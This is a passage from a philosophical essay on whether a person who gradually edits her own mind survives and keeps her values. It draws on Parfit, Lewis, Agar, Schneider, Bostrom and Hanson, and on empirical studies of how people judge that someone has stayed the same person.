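Here M′(t) is the mind's present rate and direction of change. The error in this prediction is at most K × h² / 2. If the error could be as large as one unit after a month, it could be 144 units after a year and 14,400 after ten years. A smoothly growing mind can therefore have a fair idea of what it will be like next month but may have almost no idea what it will be like in a decade.

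Smoothness limits how fast a mind changes and how abruptly it changes direction, but given enough time, the mind could still become almost anything that a smooth path reaches. Comprehension also does not pass along the chain of edits as identity does. At each step, the woman may understand what the next edit will make her, yet before the first edit she may be unable to understand what the hundredth will make her. Goertzel had in mind people who want to grow, but not without restriction, and who would be content with growth they could more or less follow. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it does not guarantee that they would like what they became.

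Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, set a much looser standard. He counted a connection as strong if it had at least half as many direct links over any day as nearly every actual person has. A chain that barely met this standard would be unbroken even though almost all the original links disappeared within a week.

### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit also devised three series of imaginary operations to test whether small differences can add up to the end of a person. In the first, the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon can flip many switches in Parfit's brain, each of which replaces a few of his memories and traits with Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that any one switch could make the difference between life and death, yet if the surgeon flips them all, nothing of Parfit's psychology is left.

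The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the patient would survive even this. If a surgeon tells you that you will be in agony, and that halfway through you will lose your memories and come to believe you are Napoleon, you will still dread the pain. This suggests that survival depends on the brain.

Parfit's Physical Spectrum supports the opposite conclusion. In this thought experiment, scientists replace a different percentage of his cells with exact duplicates in each case, and at the far end they destroy his whole body and build a replica from new matter. Since his psychology is the same in every case, most people find it least implausible that he survives in all of them.

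In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, the new cells differ from the ones they replace, so his body and mind change together. At the near end, the scientists do nothing. A little further along, the person who wakes up has eyes slightly more like Greta Garbo's, seems to remember a few scenes from her life, and enjoys acting, which Parfit did not. Near the far end, the person is like Garbo in almost every way but has a few of Parfit's habits. At the far end, the scientists destroy his brain and body and make a perfect replica of Garbo as she was at 30.

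We can no longer believe that Parfit survives every operation, because nothing connects him to the replica of Garbo. There might instead be a hidden border, so that he survives one operation but not the next, in which the scientists replace a few more cells. No experiment could find this border. At some point the person who woke up would start to deny being Parfit, but people can be wrong about who they are. *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a University of Notre Dame lecture, adds that a hidden border would give a patient an enormous reason to prefer one operation to another that is almost identical. Some philosophers of vagueness accept sharp borders that nobody can know, even for heaps of sand, but this is harder to accept when the border is supposed to separate life from death.

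Parfit allowed that a soul could create a sharp border between the patient surviving and not surviving. If the soul left once the scientists had replaced enough of the brain, they would probably notice, because the patient's psychology would suddenly change completely. He saw no evidence that anything like this would happen.

He himself thought that in the middle of the spectrum, the question of whether the patient survives has no answer. He compared it to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the same members and the same rules. If the rules do not cover revivals, nobody can say whether it is the same club, but there is nothing more to discover. The Notre Dame lecture makes a similar comparison with a professor whose benefactor gives him one cent per second for ten years. He starts poor and ends with about $3.1 million, but he did not become rich in any particular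 second.

It is hard to think of oneself this way. If somebody will be in agony tomorrow, it seems that person must either be me or not be me. Parfit observed that if we drew an arbitrary line, say at 50 percent, it could not justify treating the case on one side as ordinary survival and the case on the other as death. This was one of his reasons for thinking that identity is not what matters.

The Combined Spectrum is less damaging to the gradualist than it first appears. Its cases are alternative operations on the same man, each performed all at once, rather than successive stages in his life. Parfit himself noted that slow replacement of all his cells would leave him with the same brain and body throughout, much as a ship can survive fifty years of repairs. A gradualist can therefore say that the operation at the far end would kill the man, but that he could survive gradual changes leading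 to the same result.

But this gradualist would have to accept that Parfit could slowly turn into someone exactly like Greta Garbo, with none of Parfit's memories, beliefs or loyalties, and still be alive. Chalmers's conclusion that the original person survives would then be true, but it would offer Parfit little comfort. Anyone who can't believe that Parfit would survive this change should reject Chalmers's first premise for changes of design, and say that each step preserves the person only to a very high degree.

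A middle position may be available on the narrowest psychological view that Parfit discusses, which requires continuity of character to have a normal cause. Radical, unwanted changes made by tampering with the brain would break that continuity, but deliberate changes of character can count as normal. A woman who chooses every edit therefore has a stronger claim to remain the same person than someone whose brain a surgeon alters against their will, although rewiring her own emotions may not be a normal way to change them.

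### How small losses add up

Even if the woman survives every step, she may lose her values. Suppose each step preserves 99 percent of what she valued just before it, and the losses compound. After n steps she keeps 0.99 to the power n of what she valued at the start, which is about 37 percent after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 500. To keep 90 percent through 500 steps, she could lose only about one part in 4,700 at each step.

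Smaller steps help her only if the loss per step shrinks faster than the step does. A thousand steps that each lose a tenth of a percent also leave her with about 37 percent, because there are ten times as many of them. If a step one-tenth the size loses only one-hundredth as much, a thousand of them leave about 90 percent.

Nobody can really count values like this, and the example assumes that every change is a loss. If each step were equally likely to strengthen or weaken her concern for her brother by 1 percent, that concern would typically differ from its original strength by only about 10 percent after 100 steps and 22 percent after 500. But redesign may well push her values in the same direction each time. If Deacon is right about Williams syndrome, each enlargement of her frontal cortex might make her a little more interested in company and a little less interested in finishing her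 book.

Losses also need not compound if someone corrects them. Before the first edit, the technicians could record how the woman makes choices that involve her book and her brother, then compare every later stage with that record and repair any difference. Engineers who replace an artificial network piece by piece can similarly compare it with the original. If the technicians compared each stage only with the previous one, a 1 percent difference might look negligible every time, and the differences could add up unnoticed. The repairs can continue only if the woman still wants them after each edit.

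### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. But he accepts a later offer of a million dollars for a pill that would make him just 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity.

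The same offer comes again after each pill. The original Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, that he could safely take five. But after five pills, he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance to murder. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but he sees little harm in going down to 90 percent, and he thinks the original Gandhi was rather self-righteous. If each version of him accepts becoming 5 percent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

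Gandhi keeps his body and his memories, and each version of him is strongly connected to the one before. By almost any gradualist standard, he is the same person at the end. His judgment about how much change is acceptable changes along with his pacifism, so he never reaches a point where stopping seems urgent.

Gandhi could avoid all this by refusing the first pill, but Alexander thinks it would be odd to turn down a million dollars for such a tiny change. He suggests that Gandhi instead commit himself in advance, either by swearing to take only five pills or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this kind of limit a Schelling fence, after "Schelling point," which he uses to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. The fence lets Gandhi decide about the sixth pill before he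 takes any, while he still cares enough to decide well.

The choice of boundary matters too. Alexander describes playing a computer game the night before work. At midnight, ten more minutes always seems better than stopping, and it seems just as good at 12:10. If he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, he can see the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. After midnight, it is harder to find another stopping time that stands out. For the woman, a rule against editing the circuits involved in family attachment would probably be easier to keep than a rule against losing more than 5 percent of her love for her brother, since nobody could say exactly when she had broken the second rule.

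A fence fails if the later self no longer minds the penalty. The later Gandhi might reason that a million dollars would replace his possessions, and he already wants to set up a new fence at 90 percent. Setting a fence would also be harder in practice than in the story, where each pill has a known effect on one attitude and doesn't change Gandhi's respect for oaths. An edit to the woman's brain might weaken both her concern for her brother and her respect for promises, by unpredicted amounts. If it also made her much cleverer, she might talk her friend into releasing her. A friend who refused to listen could hold her to the original limit, but she might have found a good reason to go further.

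## The case that a large enough change ends the person by any route

Gradualists argue that the woman with the brain editor would survive because each small step would preserve her. Other philosophers agree that no single step would end her life but expect her to be gone by the last one. They think survival depends on how much connects the first mind to the last, so making the changes slowly would only delay her end.

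### A life of 900 years

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis used the example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible, a case Harold Noonan discusses in his book *Personal Identity*. At 900, Methuselah has none of the ambitions, interests or character traits he had at 24, and remembers nothing he did at that age. He has changed from year to year as everyone does, without surgery, but for far longer. Lewis thought philosophers should count it as "literally true that he will be a different person" after about a century and a half.

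Lewis's theory of persons gives this result. It divides a life into brief "person-stages," which think, talk and have beliefs much as a person does. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) describes a person as a maximal collection of stages that are all mentally continuous and connected with one another, meaning that no further stage could join the collection. According to a New York University handout on Lewis (2001), he needed the "maximal" condition because otherwise your Tuesdays alone would make up a person. Lewis compares persons to trains, but the first and last cars of a train need only be linked through the cars between them, while every stage of a person must be directly connected with every other stage. Methuselah at 24 has no such connection with Methuselah at 900, so the two stages cannot belong to the same person.

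Suppose a man lives for 900 years, each year of his life is one stage, and two stages count as connected if they are less than 150 years apart. Every run of 150 consecutive years is then a person, so 751 persons live in his body over his lifetime. Anyone who visits him in his 400th year meets 150 of them at once, all thinking the same thoughts.

Campbell (2001), in *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?*, finds the theory's implication that a visitor to an old man meets many persons at once highly implausible. Lewis had suggested counting stages instead of persons, so that the visitor meets only one stage, but Campbell argues that this doesn't save the theory. The usual psychological theory avoids the problem by requiring only an unbroken chain of psychological connections, which makes the old man the same person as his younger self.

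That answer has a problem too. Noonan compares Methuselah to a table that somebody very gradually turns into a chair. No small alteration seems to destroy the table, yet it is very plausible that no single piece of furniture lasted throughout. He asks what gradual change we could ever rule out if we insist that one did. Gradualists reply to Parfit's Combined Spectrum that its cases are separate operations, but that reply does not work here, because Methuselah lives through every stage in order.

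### Speed and total distance

Suppose the woman's links to her original self last through 100 edits and no further. She reaches that limit in just under two years if she has one edit a week, or in a century if she has one a year. On either schedule, Lewis's theory implies that nobody who was there before the first edit is still there after the limit. Going slowly gives her more time but doesn't increase the number of edits she can have before reaching it. It can still prevent an abrupt break between one stage and the next, which is what Weber's argument about new parts was meant to do.

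Lewis's postscripts give her only limited help. He says that when several persons share a stage, their shared wish to survive must be something like "let at least one of us survive." He was writing about fission, but the wish also makes sense for Methuselah. With the 150-year limit, the last person to include Methuselah's 24th year survives until his 173rd. The young man can therefore get his wish for another 149 years, but he cannot survive to 900 under any version of it.

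Distance here means lost links to an earlier self, which need not match the difference between two designs. Methuselah loses all his links while staying within the human design space, whereas a woman who added the reverse of pain and forgot nothing would leave that space but keep most of her links. If Lewis is right, she should worry less about how strange each new circuit is and more about which memories, intentions and traits she would lose by adding it.

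A person who edits herself repeatedly may not need a limit. Parfit observed in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that connectedness already varies in lives of ordinary length. A young woman saving for retirement has weaker links to herself at 80 than to herself next year. Parfit thought it could not be irrational for her to care less about the distant future because fewer of her present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. The person editing herself could take the same attitude to the hundredth edit without deciding whether she would still exist. This view permits her to care less but doesn't require it, so she can care just as much if she likes what she expects to become.

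### Memories that a stronger mind leaves behind

Methuselah's links to his earlier life fade because he lives so long. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that too much enhancement could also weaken a person's links to her earlier life. He does not oppose enhancement in general. Bronstein (2010) notes in a review of *Humanity's End* that Agar's earlier book, *Liberal Eugenics*, defended parents' use of technology to enhance their future children, provided it enriched the children's life plans. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar opposes several advocates of much larger changes, including Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

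In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar distinguishes moderate enhancement, which does not take people significantly beyond what is now possible for humans, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. A drug that gave an average student the memory of a gifted one would be moderate, while an implant that let her recall every page in a university library would be radical. As John Danaher explains in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Agar thinks moderate enhancement is good for the person who receives it but radical enhancement may not be. Agar accepts that the border between them is vague.

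Agar's distinction, like Bostrom's definition of a posthuman, concerns how much a person can do. The woman with the reverse of pain might therefore have a new kind of circuit without being radically enhanced.

Agar assumes a psychological account of identity, and part of his argument concerns autobiographical memory, a person's memory of her own life. An edit that only adds abilities could still weaken this memory. Suppose the woman learned chess from her brother and remembers dozens of their games. After a large increase in intelligence, she finds chess as trivial as most adults find tic-tac-toe, and she seldom thinks about the games anymore. People tend to retain memories that they revisit, so her memories of the games may fade over the decades.

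She could avoid this in two ways. The technicians could also improve her memory, so that it no longer depends on revisiting the past. Or she may keep thinking about the games because her brother was there, even if the chess now seems dull. Many parents find their children's board games easy but still remember them fondly. Agar's argument is strongest for memories that mattered to her mainly because the activity was difficult.

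A person would not survive a change in her values just by keeping her memories. Agar's example, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people in their sleep. The victims keep all their memories but now have the aliens' values. If survival requires only memory, these people have survived, but few viewers would want to be taken over in this way.

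Greater ability need not cause a change like that. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) calls a change radical if it alters several of a person's core values or some deeper feature of her psychology, such as her personality. By this definition, a religious convert may change radically without gaining any ability, and someone could become far more intelligent and keep her core values. Agar needs a further reason to think that a large gain in ability will make a person lose her values. The chess example provides one for values tied to a particular challenge, but it doesn't show that the woman would stop loving her brother.

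### Values that depend on being human

Agar also argues that some experiences are valuable only relative to a species. In a comment on *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Neil Levy says this view gives us "a strong reason to remain human." One of Agar's examples is the marathon. A spectator can imagine some of what an elite runner goes through, because she has been out of breath herself. She would find this much harder with a runner whose rebuilt body covered the distance in ten minutes. The rebuilt runner's marathon may mean less to human beings, including the runner's former self.

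Bostrom had already answered a similar argument, that becoming posthuman cannot be good for a human because becoming a rhododendron would not be good for a clover. He replied that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she is interested in. Being human gives her reasons to eat and sleep, but only while she remains human, and her present need for sleep is no reason to keep needing it.

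This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that belonging to a species is itself a reason to stay in it. It is less effective when applied to the woman's love for her brother. If an edit removed both that love and her wish to have it, she would have no unmet desire afterward, just as someone who didn't need sleep wouldn't miss it. Yet before the edit, she has a strong reason to refuse it. Bostrom accepts that an interest of this kind can give people reason not to change in ways that would end it.

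Bostrom gives the example of a man so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most important wishes. If one of those wishes is for him not to become posthuman, doing so might be bad for him on the whole, even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom thinks such cases are special and that most people could still keep their commitments, often better than before. The woman could probably finish her book sooner with a better mind, though whether she would still want to depends on the edit.

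### Choosing without a theory of the person

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that nobody should accept a radical enhancement without first knowing what a person is. In *Future Minds* (2008), she imagines a woman who starts in 2025 with an internet connection to her retina and extra circuits for working memory. By 2060 the woman has had so many small enhancements that she is no longer clearly human. By 2600 she differs from an artificial superintelligence only in that she was once an ordinary person.

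Schneider then asks whether the person who began the enhancements still exists after them. An espresso machine is still the same machine after the barista turns it off, but not after it melts. A person can also lose some properties and continue to exist, but she ceases to exist if she loses any of what philosophers call her essential properties. If an enhancement removes one of these, the person with the sharper mind is someone else. The main theories of the person disagree about which properties are essential.

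| Theory | What a person is | When she survives enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Soul theory | A nonphysical mind | When the same soul stays with the enhanced body |
| Materialism | The matter of her body and brain | When the enhancement leaves that matter in place |
| Patternism | Her memories and overall mental organization | When the enhancement preserves that pattern |
| No-self view | Nothing that lasts over time | The question does not arise |

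Schneider directs her detailed objections at patternism, because she thinks most transhumanists hold it. The pattern has to be able to change a little, since people learn and forget. A patternist might say that an edit is safe if it resembles the way the brain changes naturally. Schneider doubts that this would permit the edits transhumanists want. A memory chip that helps a law student or a new sense such as echolocation might be too sharp a break.

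She finds it clear enough that repairing aging cells leaves the pattern alone and that erasing someone's childhood removes an essential part of it. But she cannot say whether a person survives having a bad relationship erased from her memory, and she suspects that the route to superintelligence may consist of such unclear cases. The reverse of pain is probably one of them, since it would leave the woman's memories alone but connect to much of what she feels and wants.

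Schneider's other argument combines teletransportation with gradual replacement. She holds that a copy of an astronaut on a distant planet is a mere replica, whether or not the original dies on Earth. But someone whose neurons are replaced 1 percent at a time, like Dave's, also ends up with a brain of entirely new matter. So a replica must have taken the person's place at some point, but there is no percentage at which this could believably happen. Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

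This argument is weaker than her point about middle cases. Philosophers who handle fission by requiring that there be no rival claimant can reject its first step, and Chalmers and Weber both give reasons to treat gradual replacement differently from copying. The lack of a specific percentage is an equal problem for materialists, who would have to say how many molecules a person can lose and still survive.

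Schneider warns that without a firm theory of identity, the route to superintelligence may be an "alluring path to suicide." In *Artificial You* (2019), she extends the warning to mind design in general. She describes the self, the mind and consciousness as tools that people do not know how to use, and thinks that misusing them could kill conscious beings or make them suffer.

The woman cannot remove this doubt with a small trial edit, because whoever wakes up will remember being her and will probably report that all is well, whether or not she has survived. Philosophers have argued about the nature of persons since at least the seventeenth century and may not agree in her lifetime. She could more practically treat her uncertainty as a medical risk. If she thinks an edit has a one in five chance of ending her, she can compare it to an operation that kills one patient in five. She might accept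 that risk to cure a fatal disease, but probably not to gain a new emotion.

### Growing up as a precedent

Bostrom replied to Glannon's argument about very long lives that the same reasoning would count against growing up. He extends the comparison to radical changes in intelligence and emotion. An infant becomes an adult with vastly greater mental abilities and different emotions, and loses some abilities, such as the ability to learn to speak a new language without an accent.

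He uses this against the claim that becoming posthuman would destroy a person's identity. If the standard for identity is loose enough that the child survives growing up, an adult could also survive becoming posthuman, at least when that change is no deeper than growing up. If the standard is so strict that the child does not survive, then losing identity in that sense is not a misfortune, because nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up.

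The comparison with growing up rebuts any argument based only on the size of the change. A woman of 40 may have less in common with herself at two than she would have with herself after a dozen careful edits.

Growing up is less convincing as evidence that redesign would go well. Natural selection has shaped human development over a very long time, and a child whose mind stopped working at seven would leave no descendants. Each stage therefore works well enough to lead to the next, usually with help from adults who have been through it themselves and can recognize when something is going wrong. The woman's edited brain would have no inherited sequence of stages to follow, and nobody around her would have been through the same change and learned to recognize its problems.

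A two-year-old also has little to lose. Her wishes are mostly about the next few hours, and she has made no promises, while the woman has a half-written book and a brother who depends on her. If a child's mind never matures, something has gone wrong, but an adult can decline an edit and stay healthy.

Bostrom suggests that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune when someone didn't. That is probably true, but we might feel the same about almost any change that everyone went through. If people normally lost interest in everything except sunbathing at 50, the sunbathers might well pity a woman of 60 who was still writing novels.

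This second growing up also has no obvious end. A child reaches adulthood and can then live by fairly settled values for decades. If the woman is a child compared with her next stage, that stage may be a child compared with the one after it. The title of another of Danaher's essays on Agar, *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, describes her situation well. She could avoid it by deciding to stop at some point, but she would need a reason that her later stages would still accept.

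Besides appealing to childhood, Bostrom wants the change to be gradual, freely chosen and mostly additive. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if the woman can still use her old abilities from time to time, keeps many of her relationships, and can see the change as part of her own life story. These conditions address much of what worries Agar. For example, a woman who still played chess with her brother now and then would be less likely to forget their early games.

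Bostrom's own description of becoming posthuman suggests that the conditions may be hard to meet. Early on, while the person's abilities are still within the human range, they give up weekends in the pub with old friends and find new ones who share their more serious interests. By their 170th birthday, they speak a language that has grown out of English and can express thoughts no ordinary human could have. They are very happy, but Bostrom does not mention the old friends again.

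He does not require every condition to be met, and he thinks we should judge technological change no more strictly than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. These are better precedents than childhood in one way, because adults with settled commitments choose them. But people who make these changes keep a human brain, and they can usually talk beforehand to others who have made the same change.

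## The case that values matter more than identity

Gradualists and their critics disagree about whether the woman with the brain editor would still exist after her hundredth edit. Parfit thought she didn't need to settle that question to know what mattered. In his view, she should care about how much of her mental life would continue, and a person who wasn't strictly her might continue it just as well.

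### Surviving as two people

Parfit's argument in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* begins with real operations. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibers that connect the two halves of the upper brain. Psychologists can then show the patient a different question on each side and get a different answer from each hand. One patient complained that when he embraced his wife, his left hand sometimes pushed her away. Parfit concludes that one person's consciousness can split into two streams. He adds that many people have survived a stroke or injury that disabled one half of the upper brain.

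In Derek Parfit's version of the fission case, he is one of three identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. He assumes the two halves have the same abilities, so both resulting people are psychologically continuous with him.

Suppose surgeons transplant each half of Parfit's brain into a different body. He might die, but he would have lived if they had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, so he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He might survive as only one of the two patients, but they are equally good candidates, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. Or he might survive as both. In that case, if the patients met years later and failed to recognize each other, a single person could play tennis against himself and think he was playing a stranger.

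Parfit thinks it best to say that he is neither of the two people who result from the operation. Yet his relation to each contains everything that ordinary survival would, so he has no reason to regard the operation as death. Parfit (1993) argues that one person cannot be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival can hold between one person and two, so identity is not what matters.

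Suppose the woman divided in this way, and both women who woke up loved her brother and wanted to finish her book. They would have to settle who kept the apartment, and they might quarrel over the book, but it would be odd for her brother to mourn her as if she had died.

Lewis thought common sense could be defended against this argument. On his theory, two persons shared the body before the operation and each survived it, so identity and psychological continuity always coincide. Parfit answered that identity and psychological continuity cannot both be what matters. Lewis's solution also requires that two people were there all along, which is harder to believe than the conclusion it avoids.

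### What Parfit puts in place of identity

Another of Parfit's examples, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, has only one survivor. He imagines that he is partly paralyzed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his twin's body. People who think a person is a body would say the patient was the twin, who mistakenly believed he was Parfit. Parfit would have the operation anyway, because he would know that somebody with his brain, memories and character was going to walk again. He thinks that whether we call that person Parfit or his twin makes no further difference to what happens.

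Parfit's general argument is that if a person's survival just consists in certain physical and psychological facts, then only those facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that survival could matter in itself, and the underlying facts could matter because they add up to it. Parfit thinks this treats words as more important than reality. His answer is convincing for the head transplant, since nobody would mind losing a torso if they were sure of surviving. Somebody who believes in souls can still reject his starting point, because she thinks survival is a separate fact from the physical and psychological ones.

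Parfit thought that what matters is mostly psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. The causal requirement rules out coincidences, such as a stranger who happens to have the same thoughts. He accepted a wide range of causes, and held that being destroyed and replicated on Mars would be about as good as ordinary survival. The woman's links to her past would therefore not lose their value merely because technicians helped preserve them.

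Parfit's standard includes memories, intentions and character as well as values. In one version of his Mars story, the machine leaves the original man alive on Earth with a failing heart. His replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book, which gives the dying man some consolation. But a stranger who loved the children and wrote equally well could do the same for him. A person who cares mainly about such outcomes can go further than Parfit and ask only that her values survive. The woman's concern for her brother fits this attitude, but her wish to feel the reverse of pain does not, because nobody else can feel it for her.

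### Deciding that it is still you

One reader of *Changing Emotions* advised people to decide that they were still themselves, reasoning that people have evolved to treat whoever wakes up in the morning as the person who went to bed. The reader thought that someone who edited herself to believe that sleep ends a person would have a different belief but not a wrong one. The reader's view was that we should keep our instincts about identity where they are strong and deliberately shape them where they are weak. Another reader asked whether it would be cheating to define personal identity so that no change could disrupt it.

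Parfit partly agreed. If he replaces half the components of his audio system, he already knows what has happened, and whether he still has the same system is an uninteresting question. A court could rule that he does if the new parts cost less than half the original price, but it would not have discovered anything. He thought the same about a person in the unclear middle of one of his spectrums. But he did not think every question about minds was like this. He thought that when an injured insect wriggles, it is either in pain or not, whatever words we choose.

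The woman can therefore decide, without necessarily being mistaken, that whoever wakes up will be her, but this doesn't determine what that person will want. Suppose she signs a declaration on Monday that she will survive Tuesday's edit, and the edit happens to remove her attachment to her brother. On Wednesday her successor doesn't return his calls, despite having her name, bank account and half-written book.

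Deciding that a changed future self will be someone else does not protect one's values either. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to agree, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The document and her promise protect the peasants, and would do so just as well if he regarded the later man as himself.

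A decision may have more effect if the successor also makes it. A woman who regards old promises as her own has a reason to keep them that a stranger would lack. But a technology that can alter her love for her brother could also alter whether she regards those promises as her own. It could even make her certain that she is the same person, in which case her certainty would be no evidence that anything else had survived.

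### Which changes make someone seem like a different person

Parfit's readers may accept that identity matters less than they thought and still wonder whether friends would recognize someone who keeps her values as the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, put this question to members of the public in five studies. They asked 148 Americans to imagine Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Different participants read that he had lost different abilities, and they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim.

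When Jim had not changed mentally, the average was 2.3. It was 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories of his life or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. This last loss was the only one that took the average past the midpoint of 4, and only slightly.

In another study, 209 people rated how much pills that each removed a single trait would change a person, from 0 percent ("the same person as before") to 100 percent ("completely different now"). In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self.

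| Kind of trait | Average change from a pill | Average change in an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Desires scored no higher than memories, which matters to anyone who hopes to preserve a person by preserving their goals. Losing the wish to be a doctor scored 36 percent, while losing empathy for the suffering of others scored 64 percent. An inability to recognize celebrities scored 19 percent, and an inability to recognize loved ones scored 69 percent.

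In three studies, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose found instead that judgments of identity depended directly on whether a person had kept their purpose in life, and that moral considerations played no direct role. One of their characters was an immoral person whose special skill was hacking. If they are right, a writer who woke up with no interest in writing might no longer seem to be the same person, even if she was as kind as ever.

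### Families of patients with dementia

People who have lived with somebody who changed can provide better evidence than people imagining the effects of a pill. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, through online support groups. Of the patients they described, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. The other 58, who served as a comparison group, had ALS, which mainly affects movement.

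The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and how far 64 traits had changed. Strohminger and Nichols analyzed the 15 traits most closely related to morality and the 15 least related. The relatives also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much the patient was "still the same person underneath." The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three illnesses interfered with daily life to about the same degree, so disability alone does not explain the difference.

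Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the separate contribution of each kind of change. With everything else in the model equal, perceived loss of identity was 0.73 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of change in moral traits. The figure for language problems was 0.15. The figures for memory loss (-0.03) and changes in nonmoral personality were indistinguishable from zero. The model explained 65 percent of the variation in how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed.

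The evidence against memory loss as a predictor is less decisive among the Alzheimer's patients alone. Its estimate in that group was 0.28, which was not statistically significant, but 114 patients may be too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The same relatives supplied both sets of ratings, so a wife who already felt that her husband was a stranger might have judged his honesty more harshly. Still, moral change was the strongest predictor in every version of the analysis.

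Perceived loss of identity was also associated with a worse relationship, and it statistically accounted for the whole link between moral change and the relationship's decline. The woman's brother might therefore feel that he had lost the sister he knew, even if every philosopher agreed that she had survived.

### Changes for the better

The most famous case of this kind is Phineas Gage, a railroad worker. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and friends said that the crueler man who recovered was "no longer Gage." Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, wondered whether they would have said so if he had become kinder. He gave each of 140 people a story in which either a kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they thought the original man no longer existed.

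The average was 3.26 when he became worse and 2.61 when he became better, although the change was equally large in both stories. Both averages fall on the "same person" side of the scale. The difference is modest, but Tobia found a similar one with the Russian nobleman. Participants were more inclined to think the young man was gone when he lost his socialist ideals (3.63) than when he started out opposed to them and later wanted to give the land away (2.85).

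Tobia finds the same pattern in the novel *Flowers for Algernon*. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, becomes exceptionally intelligent after surgery, and many readers feel that his real self has emerged. When the effect wears off, the loss feels like a death, even though he is returning to something close to his original state. If survival depended on how much a person changed, gaining the intelligence and losing it should threaten his survival about equally.

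Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change, for better or worse, is part of what makes someone the same person or simply distorts people's judgments. The second is more plausible, because observers have to use their own values to decide which changes are improvements. If the woman became indifferent to money and status, her friends at a monastery might say she had become her true self, while her friends at a bank might say she was no longer the same person.

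### What observers can judge

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues suspected that participants in these studies were not talking about numerical identity. They repeated Tobia's experiment and found the same difference between improvement and decline. They also asked how many people the story described, apart from the doctors and two characters who argue about it. In the final sample of 268, 92 percent of those who read about a decline and 93 percent of those who read about an improvement answered "one." The story said that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn, and participants in both groups tended to agree that the man after the accident was born there.

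Their version of the transplant story gave a similar result. People were less willing to call the patient "still Jim" if he had lost his conscience or his memories, though the difference between those two cases was smaller than before and no longer statistically significant. Whatever he had lost, most people said there was one person in the story and that he had been born in Chicago.

The word "person" seems to have both a descriptive sense and a sense that involves values. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* compares it with other concepts that have both. We might say that a man who paints for a living is not really an artist, because he cares only about the money, without denying that he paints. Likewise, a wife who says that her husband is gone may mean that he has lost what she most valued in him, while still considering him the same person in the descriptive sense.

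Such judgments are good evidence about which changes damage relationships and what people usually mean when they say that somebody has changed beyond recognition. They can't show whether the woman would survive an edit, and they may not show what she would miss most. Strohminger and Nichols point out that a person who lost all memory of her own life might feel more adrift than her friends would think. Their examples also all involve ordinary human traits, and nobody has asked families about a relative with a new emotion.

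### Descendants who want other things

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether later minds ought to keep earlier values. He argues that people have never managed to pass their values on intact, and that our ancestors would dislike much about how we live. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by uploaded human brains, which he calls emulations. In his account of the past, foragers shared food and resented anyone who gave orders, while farmers placed more value on hard work, marriage, religion and rank. People in rich industrial countries have since moved partly back toward forager values. Hanson expects emulations, who would compete for wages near subsistence, to move toward farmer values again. He also regards artificial minds as our descendants, and expects their values to keep changing in the same way.

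Hanson doesn't promise that we would like the results, but he argues that we already accept such changes in our grandchildren, and that preventing them would require somebody to control what every later mind could want. He would rather rely on law, which already lets people live peacefully beside neighbors whose values they don't share. The woman could follow this advice by putting money in trust for her brother, much as the nobleman signed his document. Her brother would then have an income whatever she became, though he might have preferred to keep her as his sister.

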